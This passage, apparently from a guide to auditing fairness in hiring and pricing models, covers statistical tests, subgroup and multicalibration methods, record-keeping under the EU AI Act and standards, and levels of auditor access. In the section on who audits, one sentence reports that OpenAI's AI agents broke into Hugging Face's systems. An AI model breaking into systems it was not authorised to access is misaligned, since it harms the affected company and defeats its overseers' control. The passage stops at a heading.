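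Besides the measure and the tolerance, a team should fix the sample size and the type of test in advance, and report the interval along with the verdict. The interval can also help show when a verdict might depend on numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same models under different settings and checked whether gaps stayed below 5 points. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts where the 95% interval contained the tolerance, 6 changed with the settings, while none of the other 43 did.

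A standard tolerance can also mean different things in different populations. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), which considers decisions about people in particular places, proposes simulating a fair process in the population under audit and comparing the observed disparity with the simulated one. This helps auditors interpret a gap, but the result depends on what they define as fair.

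### Selection-rate ratios in small samples

Ratios are especially unreliable in small samples. Suppose two groups have 10 applicants each and everyone has the same 50% chance of selection. The selection-rate ratio will still fall below four-fifths in 56% of cases. With 100 applicants per group, it does so in about 10% of cases.

The standard interval for a ratio R of two selection rates s uses logarithms:

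ln R ± 1.96 × √((1 − s_A)/(n_A s_A) + (1 − s_B)/(n_B s_B))

The CV model's ratio is 0.63, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.72, so it clearly misses a minimum of 0.8. With 100 applicants per group and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.41 to 0.97, and the company could not tell whether the model met the minimum.

*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the four-fifths rule misses many real cases of adverse impact and flags fair procedures a substantial fraction of the time. In simulations, *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* found that adding a significance test removed many of the false alarms. But a significance test also makes it harder to detect real differences in small groups. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, a better remedy, given in the EEOC's guidelines (1978), is to consider results over a longer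 period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

### Testing prices

A pricing model sets a price for everyone instead of selecting some people, so auditors usually test it with a regression that estimates how much a person's group adds to the price after accounting for legitimate risk factors. Huang and Hooker point out that the standard formula for the uncertainty of this estimate assumes that prices contain random error, but most pricing algorithms always return the same price for the same customer. The regression's predictions differ from the actual prices because the regression is simpler than the algorithm. They recommend "sandwich" standard errors, which do not assume random error.

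They applied this to car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 insurers in Illinois, all for the same imaginary driver at different addresses. The corrected standard errors were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the usual ones, by a factor of up to 2.6. Every insurer failed the equivalence test. People in mostly non-white postcodes paid $34 to $158 a year more than people in white postcodes of comparable risk. The insurance industry disputes the measure of risk, which is a state average and not each insurer's own figure. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration.

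The correction mattered most in a test for proxies. The auditor runs the regression with and without the protected attribute and checks whether the effect of a suspected proxy changes. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty in that change because it treats the two regressions as independent, although they use the same prices. The test flagged 16 insurers with the corrected formula and none with the usual one.

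### Combinations of groups

A model can treat women and men alike, and Black and white people alike, and still discriminate against Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, with equal numbers of people in each of the four combinations of race and gender.

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
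| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Anyone who checked race and sex separately would find perfect demographic parity. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they trained ordinary models on real data.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With 18 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 262,144 ways to choose which of them a group's members must have. Computation is a bigger obstacle than data, because the sample needed to estimate the rates for all the large groups grows only in proportion to the number of characteristics.

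Kearns and colleagues measure a subgroup's disadvantage by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. For Black women in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. They prove that searching for a disadvantaged subgroup is equivalent to learning to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the model selects half of all applicants and a rule predicts its decisions with an accuracy of 0.5 + γ, then either the people the rule predicts will be selected or everyone else have a weighted difference of at least γ/2. The rule "everyone except Black women is selected" is right 75% of the time, so γ is 0.25 and γ/2 is 0.125, the same value calculated for Black women above.

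Computer scientists have strong evidence that this kind of prediction problem is hard in the worst case, even for simple rules such as "female and over 50 and disabled". If it is, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a disadvantaged subgroup whenever one exists. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) shows that even establishing that such a subgroup exists, without identifying it, is hard, but that the search is feasible for some well-behaved kinds of data.

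The equivalence also suggests a practical test, because learning algorithms often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. A team can take these steps:

1. Train an ordinary model to predict the decisions from protected attributes alone.
2. Read off the groups for which it predicts unusually high or low selection rates.
3. Measure those groups' rates on new data.

Confirming that a model does badly on a group found by searching requires new data, because a long enough search will find a group that did badly by chance. In the extreme case, the search could pick out exactly the people the model got wrong, which would make any imperfect model look unfair. Kearns and colleagues used such a search during training as well. On data about US communities with 18 protected attributes, their algorithm roughly equalised false positive rates across all groups that a weighted sum of those attributes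 could define, and its predictions remained useful. A disadvantaged group may still exist even if a search finds none.

Weighting gaps by group size can hide large gaps in small groups. A group with 1% of the applicants and a 50-point gap scores 0.005, while a group with half of the applicants and a 2-point gap scores 0.01. Without the weighting, though, the gaps measured in small groups are mostly noise. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group in which a gap can be statistically significant. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least 9 people in a group of 10 for the gap to be significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

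Their method uses the normal interval when the group and everyone else each have at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. For smaller counts, it adds one to each of the four counts, draws many sets of rates that are plausible given the totals, and uses the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. This interval reflects the uncertainty in a small group's results, but it can still be wide. Their tests also assume there is no gap unless the data show otherwise, so the lack of a flag does not show that the model meets the fairness requirement for that group.

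*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured how often a test detects a 15-point gap built into the data. The test found the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a group unresolved when it is too small to test reliably, and either collecting more data, merging it with similar groups or protecting it with a policy that doesn't depend on statistical significance.

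### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies calibration within groups to a very large collection of overlapping groups. A score is multicalibrated if, in every group in the collection and at every score value, the share of people who have the outcome matches the score to within a tolerance α. The collection might contain every group defined by a combination of four features. Groups need not involve a protected attribute.

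The procedure repairs a score step by step:

1. Choose the collection of groups, leaving out any with less than a share γ of the population.
2. Start with any score, such as that of an existing model.
3. For each group and each score value, compare the score with the share of those people who have the outcome.
4. Where they differ by more than α, shift the scores of those people by the difference.
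5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no group needs a correction.

The process must end because every correction reduces the average squared error of the scores, which cannot fall below zero. If a share w of the population has scores that are wrong by d on average, shifting those scores by d reduces the error by w × d².

The three-score model is calibrated in A and B, but it gives 80 of B's 200 qualified applicants a score of 0.1. Suppose that 100 applicants with that score hold a trade certificate, all of them from B, and that 60 of them are qualified. The procedure raises these 100 applicants' scores from 0.1 to 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the model now selects them, and B's true positive rate rises from 60% to 90%, compared with 86% in A. Everyone still faces the same threshold, and the correction does not use group membership. A later round would lower the scores of the remaining applicants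 with a score of 0.1, who lack the certificate, because fewer than 10% of them are qualified.

This barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the average squared error need be at most 6α higher than that of the best model in any chosen set. The amount of data required is a greater drawback. The number of labelled cases in their guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving α multiplies it by about 45 and halving γ by about 3. The procedure also uses earlier answers to decide what to check next on the same data, which can lead to overfitting. To prevent this, the researchers add random noise to each answer, using differential privacy. In the worst case, finding a miscalibrated group is as hard as finding a disadvantaged one.

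Multicalibration cannot repair a faulty label, and it does not equalise error rates. The researchers who proposed it defend leaving error rates unequal with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They argue that a genetic test should look beyond ancestry and predict accurately within each population, rather than understate Ashkenazi Jews' risk to equalise errors. They accept that a team may need a different remedy where past discrimination has shaped the data.

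### When nobody recorded the group

The most reliable way to learn which groups applicants belong to is to ask them, where the law permits it (the EU restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health). Some applicants will not answer, and they may differ from those who do.

A company can calculate how much the missing answers could change the gap in selection rates. Suppose 900 applicants say they belong to A and the CV model selects 342 of them, while 900 say they belong to B and it selects 216. Another 200 do not answer, and the model selects 62 of them. The gap is largest if all 62 belong to A and the 138 rejected people belong to B, which gives selection rates of 404/962 for A and 216/1,038 for B. It is smallest if the 62 belong to B and the 138 belong to A, which gives 342/1,038 for A and 278/962 for B. Before allowing for sampling error, the gap is therefore between 4 and 21 percentage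 points, so A has the higher selection rate whichever group each of the 200 people belongs to.

The usual alternative is to infer race from names and addresses. The common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, but members of B are half as likely as members of A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to B are then 7/3 × 1/2 = 7/6, a probability of 54%, so recording the applicant as a member of B has a 46% chance of being wrong.

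Such errors can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. In the table, the method misclassifies 20% of each group. In the middle column, the errors are unrelated to the model's decisions. In the last column, the method misclassifies people because they live in the other group's neighbourhoods, and the model also favours applicants from A's neighbourhoods. The model selects 40 of the 200 people from A whom the method places in B, and 80 of the 200 people from B whom the method places in A.

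| | True groups | Random errors | Errors linked to address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A | 38% | 35.2% | 42% |
| Selection rate, B | 24% | 26.8% | 20% |
| Gap in points | 14 | 8.4 | 22 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

If group labels were wrong at random for 26% of each group, the ratio would rise above 0.8 and the CV model would appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. A team that relies on inferred groups should test the inference method on some people whose group it knows, and check whether the method's errors are related to the model's decisions.

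Deliberate errors are easier to handle. In randomised response, which Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, apply to fairness, a random device makes each person report their true group with a known probability, such as 80%, and another group otherwise. The company never knows anyone's group for certain, but it knows the error rate, and the errors are random by design. If it measures selection rates of 35.2% and 26.8%, and the groups are equally large, it can solve two equations:

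0.8a + 0.2b = 35.2 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 26.8

The solution is a = 38 and b = 24, which are the true rates. If the groups differ in size, the company first has to estimate their sizes in the same way. Protecting privacy makes the result less precise, because the correction divides the gap by 0.6 and so enlarges its margin of error. The company needs roughly 2.8 times as many people to get the same margin.

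Mozannar and colleagues also prove that a model that does not use the reported group satisfies exact parity for the true groups if and only if it does so for the reported ones. This does not hold for models that use the reported group, which may look fair and still discriminate. They provide a similar audit method for teams that know only some people's groups, which would suit a company that can ask only a sample of its applicants.

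### When nobody learns the outcome

After release, the company learns whether the applicants it selected are qualified, but not whether those it rejected are. It can still calculate selection rates and positive predictive values. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) suggests that New York City's law on hiring software requires only the selection-rate ratio because companies can compute it without true labels.

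The true positive rate depends on the missing outcomes. The CV model selects 320 qualified applicants from A and rejects 620 people. If none of the rejected people is qualified, the true positive rate is 100%, and if all of them are, it is 34%. For B, the range is 17% to 100%. These ranges are too wide to show whether the two groups' rates differ by more than 5 points.

The company can narrow its estimates of the true positive rates by giving the work test to a random sample of rejected applicants. In a sample of 100 from each group, it should find about 13 qualified people in A and 5 in B. Scaling up to all rejected applicants gives about 80 qualified people in A and 40 in B, and so a true positive rate of 80% in each group. With samples this small, the gap between the two rates has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the company would have to combine results over many months.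 The sample has to be random because if recruiters pick rejected applicants who look promising, the company will overestimate how many qualified people it missed, perhaps more in one group than in the other.

Welfare agencies have the same problem. They learn only about the claims they check, so they need to investigate some claims at random. The problem also affects retraining. If the company retrains the model only on people the old model selected, the new training data will leave out the qualified applicants the old model overlooked.

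Other outcomes, such as whether a loan is repaid, can take years to observe, and checking the results repeatedly in the meantime raises the risk of a false alarm. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) addresses this problem for reoffending. Its test shuffles the race labels among comparable people many times to estimate what differences chance alone produces. It then reports the earliest time a disparity is detectable, while keeping the chance of any false alarm over the whole follow-up period at or below a set level.

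### Monitoring after release

A model that passes before release can later exceed the tolerance if the applicants change or if someone updates the model or moves the threshold. The company should track at least the following figures.

| Figure | What it needs | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate in each group | Group records | Different applicants, or a change to the threshold |
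| Positive predictive value in each group | Outcomes of selected applicants | Selection no longer means the same in each group |
| Qualified share in a random sample of rejected applicants | Work tests for the sample | The model overlooks more qualified people in one group |
| Average score in each group | Stored scores | New applicants differ from the training data |
| Share of applicants whose group is unknown | Group records | The measured gaps are becoming less reliable |

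Repeated testing produces false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. If the company tests four independent figures a month, the chance is 91%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each of 12 monthly tests a 0.4% chance of a false alarm. If the company has labels for everyone and 1,000 new applicants per group each month, this correction raises the alarm threshold for the gap in true positive rates from 6.8 to about 10 percentage points.

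Reducing false alarms also slows detection. A true gap of 10 points would set off this alarm in only about half of the months, though almost certainly at least once within six months. A true gap of 6 points could go undetected for much longer. The company therefore needs a second test on pooled data. A full year's 12,000 applicants per group give a margin of about 2 points, which is small enough for an equivalence test against the 5-point tolerance, provided the model did not change during the year.

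Repetition can also produce false passes. If a model's gap is exactly at the tolerance, an equivalence test wrongly passes it up to 5% of the time. A team that retests such a model every month on new data, and stops at the first pass, can have a 46% chance of getting a false pass within a year. The requirement should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and count all of them. It should also name the person who responds to an alarm and state what happens to the model in the meantime, because a team that decides these things after seeing the figures can find reasons to delay.

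## Keeping the records an auditor needs

The company in the CV example promised that someone outside the team could rebuild both confusion tables for any past month, so it has to save the records this requires while the system runs.

Auditability is a property that a team builds into a system. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, defines it as the ability to collect and provide the evidence about a system's "operation and use" that an audit needs. This is too narrow for fairness because it leaves out choices the team made before anyone used the system, such as the label and the tolerance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives a broader definition that also covers the technical and organisational processes behind a system.

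Auditability is what makes an audit possible. It differs from transparency, which means that information about a system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its results. A company could publish its model's code and still be unable to show which version rejected an applicant last March. An auditor can check even a secret neural network that nobody can explain by running it again and comparing the results, provided the company kept the exact model and its inputs.

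### Questions and records

| An auditor's question | The record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which model made this decision? | Decision log, and a fixed copy of that version of the model and its code |
| On what input? | The CV, and the features that the software extracted from it |
| With what threshold? | Decision log, and a dated history of the settings |
| Trained on which data? | Data documentation, and a fixed copy of the data |
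| Under which constraint, and why? | A note of the criterion, the tolerance and the reasons, written before training |
| What did the tests show? | Test reports for the released model and for every rejected candidate |
| Who approved it, and for what use? | Model documentation with a dated signature |
| Did a person change the result? | Override record |

Data documentation describes where the CVs came from, what period they cover, who decided which applicants were "qualified", and how the company learned each applicant's group. Model documentation covers the model's purpose, its inputs, its known weaknesses and its error rates for each group.

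Engineers identify each version of a file by its hash, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes, because anyone can overwrite a file without changing its name. If the hash in the log matches that of the file the company hands over, the auditor has the right file. The same code produces a different model from different data or settings, so the team needs to record the exact versions of all three together. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each training run an identifier that lets an engineer reconstruct the whole process that produced a model.

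In the note on the criterion, the company might explain that it equalises true positive rates because every past applicant took the same work test, and why it accepts a gap of 5 points but not 10. The "bias profile" in the draft European standard on bias would include much of this information.

Teams are most tempted to throw away the results of candidate models that failed. A US employer needs these results as evidence that it looked for a less discriminatory alternative. They also show how many times the team tested before a model passed, which an auditor can't tell from a report of the pass alone.

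Overrides matter because they change applicants' outcomes. Suppose a model selects 38% of group A and 24% of group B, with 1,000 applicants in each group, and recruiters then select 30 of the rejected applicants from group A and 5 from group B. The final selection rates are 41% and 24.5%, so the gap has grown from 14 percentage points to 16.5. An auditor who examined only the model's decisions would miss this increase.

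### A log entry, and a complaint traced through it

The ISO/IEC draft suggests that a log entry can contain a time, a source, an event type code, the data and a severity level. An entry for an invented applicant could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 2026-03-03T14:02:07Z |
| Source | CV screening service |
| Event and severity | Decision, routine |
| Applicant | 7F31 (a code that replaces the name) |
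| CV | Hash 41be…, in the CV archive |
| CV reader | Version 1.8 |
| Extracted features | File 7F31-1 |
| Model | Version 3.2, hash 9c04… |
| Score | 0.47 |
| Threshold | 0.50, settings version 14 |
| Random draw | None |
| Result | Not selected |
| Human review | None so far |

The CV reader is a supplier's program that turns CVs into features for the model. The company stores each applicant's group separately from the entry, under the same code, so that few people can see it.

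In August the applicant complains that the company rejected her even though she holds the trade certificate mentioned in the advert. By then the company is using version 3.4 of the model. An auditor could work back through the records as follows.

1. Find the entry, using the key that links names to codes. If the company has lost the key or deleted the log, the investigation ends here.
2. Compare the CV with the extracted features. The CV lists the certificate but the features do not, because version 1.8 of the reader skipped text inside tables. If the company had kept only the features, the rejection would look correct.
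3. Run version 3.2 on the stored features. The score is 0.47, as logged. With the certificate added it is 0.58, enough for selection. If the company had overwritten version 3.2, it could only run version 3.4, whose scores prove nothing about a decision in March.
4. Look up settings version 14. It shows that the head of recruitment approved a threshold of 0.50. Without this history, nobody could rule out that someone had raised the threshold the day before.
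5. Search for other CVs with the same fault. There are 50, and 40 of them come from group B. Without group records, the company could correct all 50 decisions but would not know that the fault mainly affected B.
6. Read the test report and the data documentation. The test applicants had typed their details into a web form, so the CV reader never processed them. Without the data documentation, nobody could explain how the system passed its fairness test.

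### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act has separate rules for technical documentation and for logs. Both take effect at the same time as the other duties for high-risk systems, which for CV screening is December 2027.

Technical documentation has to show that the system complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* first lists the system's purpose, its provider, and its version and how that relates to earlier ones. In the text reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), it also requires the testing procedures, the test data, and the metrics for accuracy and for "potentially discriminatory impacts". Test logs and all test reports must be included, dated and signed by the people responsible. The wording doesn't specify whether "all test reports" includes reports on models that the team rejected. Smaller companies may give the same information on a simplified form, which the European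 Parliament and Council told the Commission to draw up.

The rule on logs is much less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and by the organisation that uses the system. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The company guidance page *Record-Keeping*, from BAUER GROUP, wrongly presents that list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A provider of CV-screening software has to decide for itself what to log, and Article 12 does not mention scores, thresholds or model versions.

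Providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity for 10 years after the system goes on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* sets out. They must also keep the logs they control, but for a minimum of only six months, and the same minimum applies to organisations that use the system. In the system's third year, an authority could therefore read the report of the test the model passed before release but find no record of any decision from the first year.

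Six months is a minimum, though, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. It is too short for the CV company. If the company had kept logs for only six months and the applicant above had complained in October, her entry would already have been deleted. The yearly test on pooled results also needs more than six months of logs.

### What the standards add

EN 18286 is a European standard on quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its systems comply. It supports Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, reports that it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, so companies that follow it are presumed to comply.

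The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has chapters on responsibilities, documented information, data management, suppliers and changes to systems. It defines traceability as the ability to trace a system's history, including how people specified, developed, tested, operated and retired it. That definition is broader than logging and would cover the team's choice of fairness criterion. The draft also defines "quality" as compliance with regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general quality standard, includes customers' expectations. Following the standard shows that a company has a procedure for approving models, but not that a particular model treats groups equally.

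Two further standards deal with logs, and neither is final. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, was open for comment from 28 May to 27 July 2026. CEN's catalogue entry for it gives a publication date of May 2027, about six months before the duties begin.

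The 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to log, and the European standard connects this to Article 12. The draft requires providers to explain and justify which events they log, how accurate the timestamps are and what limits privacy imposes. They must also specify what happens when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. The CV company could hold applications back until logging works again. Under the draft, the events that trigger a log entry include ordinary operation, human intervention and the automatic detection of unwanted bias.

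VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes the information to log mostly in terms of errors: error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery. A log designed around errors would be of little use in a discrimination case, because no software fails when a model rejects a qualified applicant.

The European draft has a similar limit. It interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system could pass this check and still misread the CV of the applicant with the certificate, so she needs to know more. The draft is more helpful on retention, because it requires the provider of a system that can cause irreversible harm to keep logs until the harm can be identified, which may take much longer than six months.

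### Keeping personal data long enough

Logs about job applicants are personal data, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping them does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Data on ethnic origin is the hardest case, because the company must delete it once it has corrected the bias.

A company can limit the conflict between deleting personal data and keeping evidence for auditors by setting a different retention period for each type of record, with legal advice on each. It might delete CVs after 18 months but keep scores, thresholds and model versions for several years, stored under codes instead of names. An auditor could then still recount how many people the model selected, but could no longer check a disputed score against the CV. For data on ethnicity, an authorised employee outside the modelling team could check each month's totals by ethnic group against the individual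 records, then sign them before the company deletes those records. The signed totals are weaker evidence than the records themselves, because a later auditor has to trust the employee.

### Random decisions

Some systems decide partly at random. The mixture of models in the training example draws a number between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and if the number is above 21/22 (about 0.955), it uses the model that rejects everyone in group A. Suppose a strong applicant from A draws 0.97 and is rejected. If the log omits the draw, an auditor who reruns the system will probably see her selected and may conclude that the log is wrong.

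Storing the draw solves this problem but does not prove the draw was honest. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. An employee who could choose the seed might try several until a favoured applicant got through. To prevent this, the company can fix the seed before applications arrive, give its hash to someone outside the team, and calculate each draw from the seed and the applicant's code. Nobody who knows the seed should be able to choose the codes. An auditor can later recompute every draw.

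Hardware and numerical precision can also shift a score slightly, so the company should record both, especially for applicants close to the threshold.

### Evidence that suppliers hold

If the company buys its screening system, the vendor has the training data and the test reports, while the company has the overrides and knows whom it hired. A third firm may supply the CV reader. Each could keep perfect records of its own part without anyone checking how the parts work together, as happened with the trade certificate.

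Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that cover these connections. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58, nearly two-thirds of which proposed a new approach rather than applying an existing one. Their search ended in November 2024, so it misses recent work. They also cite a count by Rismani and others in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and 3% examined the full system. Aviation, by contrast, requires audits of how components fit together, and engineers must test the whole system for system-level faults. The fault in the CV reader is of the kind that a test of the model alone cannot find.

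If a supplier cuts off access to a model, the company using it also loses the evidence it could get by rerunning past decisions. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The cutoff disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

The amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The Act leaves the details to the contract, so the company should ask the CV reader's supplier for notice before each update, a working copy of every version for as long as the company keeps its logs, and permission for an auditor to run those copies.

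### Models that change after approval

An approval covers one version of a system, and a small change can make it out of date. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45, for example, can change every rate in the confusion tables without changing the model file. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Providers can describe planned changes in the technical documentation. The vendor of the CV system could test thresholds from 0.40 to 0.60 before release and document the range in which the gap stays within 5 points.

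Frequent updates also make testing harder. If the company updates the model every month, each version gets only 1,000 applicants per group, too few to pass the equivalence test. The company can instead test each new version on a year's stored CVs, if it may lawfully keep them, knows which applicants were qualified, and did not train the model on those CVs.

### Records that nobody can use

Drawing on earlier research, Verma and colleagues report that developers often work on several projects at once and see documentation as slow and optional. They also say that requirements for AI documentation are less clear than those in healthcare, and that enforcement is weaker. As a result, they say, records lack detail about how companies processed and labelled their data. This is believable, but it describes habits and does not measure how often an outsider can reconstruct a decision.

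More documentation would not necessarily help an auditor. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures, which arise from how people delegate work to a system, oversee it and correct it. Suppose a log states that a recruiter reviewed 200 rejections, and the timestamps show that the reviews took four minutes in total. The entry is complete, but the recruiter spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each rejection, which is too short to read a CV. To make the override record useful, the company should log when the recruiter opened each CV, what the screen showed and the reason for each decision.

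The quarterly recount in the company's auditability requirement would not reveal a missing CV or a lost model version, because it starts from the stored scores. A stricter test is to pick past decisions at random and ask someone outside the team to reproduce each score from the original CV, using only the records. If all 20 of 20 attempts succeed, the company can be 95% confident that at least 86% of its decisions are reproducible.

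## Giving auditors access and proving claims without disclosure

Good records help an auditor only if the company lets the auditor see them. How much a company shows usually depends on who the auditor is.

### Who pays, who asks and who publishes

A company's own staff carry out internal audits, and outside firms it hires carry out commissioned audits. Regulators, journalists and researchers carry out independent audits on their own initiative.

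| | Internal | Commissioned | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The company | The regulator, publisher or research funder |
| Who sets the questions | The company | The company and the auditor, in a contract | The auditor |
| Who may publish | The company | Whoever the contract allows | The auditor, within the law |
| Usual access | Everything | What the contract grants | Outputs or public records, unless a law grants more |

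Internal auditors can get a fault fixed before release, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't consider internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. They expect external audits to be objective, which is too optimistic when the company negotiates the terms. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, give an example from outside fairness. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. On similar terms, the company in the CV example could limit an audit to true positive rates, where its model has no gap, and remove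 the selection-rate ratio of 0.63 from the report.

Independent auditors often get little access to the systems they examine. ProPublica chose its own questions about COMPAS and published the answers, but it worked from scores and criminal records, not from the program itself. In the EU, member states appoint independent organisations called notified bodies to check high-risk systems. Verma and colleagues list hiring among the fields these bodies cover, but the AI Act lets providers of CV-screening software assess themselves. A law can require an outside audit but still let the company choose and pay the auditor.

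### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal about the CV model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | Decisions on CVs that the auditor submits | Selection rates, and error rates if the auditor knows who is qualified |
| Scores | The number behind each decision | Calibration, and the effect of other thresholds |
| Internals | The model's weights and intermediate calculations | How the model combines features, including possible proxies |
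| Training data | Past CVs, labels and group records | A biased label, or test CVs that the team also used for training |
| Documents and staff | Logs, test reports and interviews | Why the team chose its tolerance, and how many models failed before one passed |

Deeper access to one component can reveal less than black-box access to the whole system. The CV reader, for example, skipped text inside tables. An auditor could find that fault by submitting the same CV twice, first with the trade certificate in a table and then in plain text, but not by studying the model's weights.

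Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They add that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the system that the company actually uses. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum level of access need not be sufficient. The practical question is how much auditors gain from deeper access.

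### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

To measure this, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small neural networks, each on 5,000 invented records from its own randomly generated population. Every record had five inputs, including a protected attribute with two values. The researchers penalised differences between the groups when training some models and rewarded such differences when training others, to produce a wide range of gaps. They measured each model's gap in selection rates on 10,000 other records.

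The auditor in this experiment was also a neural network. It received a set of queries, half from each group, together with the model's responses, and estimated the gap. The researchers trained it on 1,155 of the models, telling it the measured gaps, used 242 to tune it and tested it on the remaining 253. They varied three resources together:

| Resource | Range |
|---|---|
| Access | The prediction alone, then the score, then three layers of intermediate calculations, starting with the one nearest the output |
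| Queries | 4 to 100 for each estimate |
| Computing power | Auditing networks with 500 to 200,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) |

More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing network had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger auditing network reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large auditing network, the predictions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate of the gap. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

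The benefit of computing power is less certain than that of queries. Each extra query gave the auditing network more numbers to process, so with 100 queries the smallest networks had room for only one unit per layer. Their poor performance may explain some of the improvement seen with larger networks.

Access mattered much more in a separate task, where an auditing network had to determine whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query. The researchers measured how often the network rated a false answer as more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would give 50%. With access only to predictions, the network stayed at about 50% regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, access to the model's score added 8 points, the layer nearest the output added 6, and the layer nearest the input added 5, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The average with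 full access was therefore only about 69%.

These results may not carry over to real systems. The models had five inputs, while a CV model may have hundreds. The researchers drew the queries from the same population they used to measure the gap, so the experiment did not test what happens when an auditor's CVs differ from those of real applicants. It also covered selection rates but not error rates. A real auditor does not have a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers studying what access auditors should have, and say other tasks may give different results.

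The experiment supports Casper and colleagues on some questions but not all. An auditor who wants to measure a gap in selection rates should ask for more queries before asking for the weights. One who doubts the company's answers needs to see more than predictions. Explaining a gap may require other evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw in the health program by comparing its scores with records of patients' illnesses, and access to the weights could not have replaced those records.

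### Trade secrets and privacy

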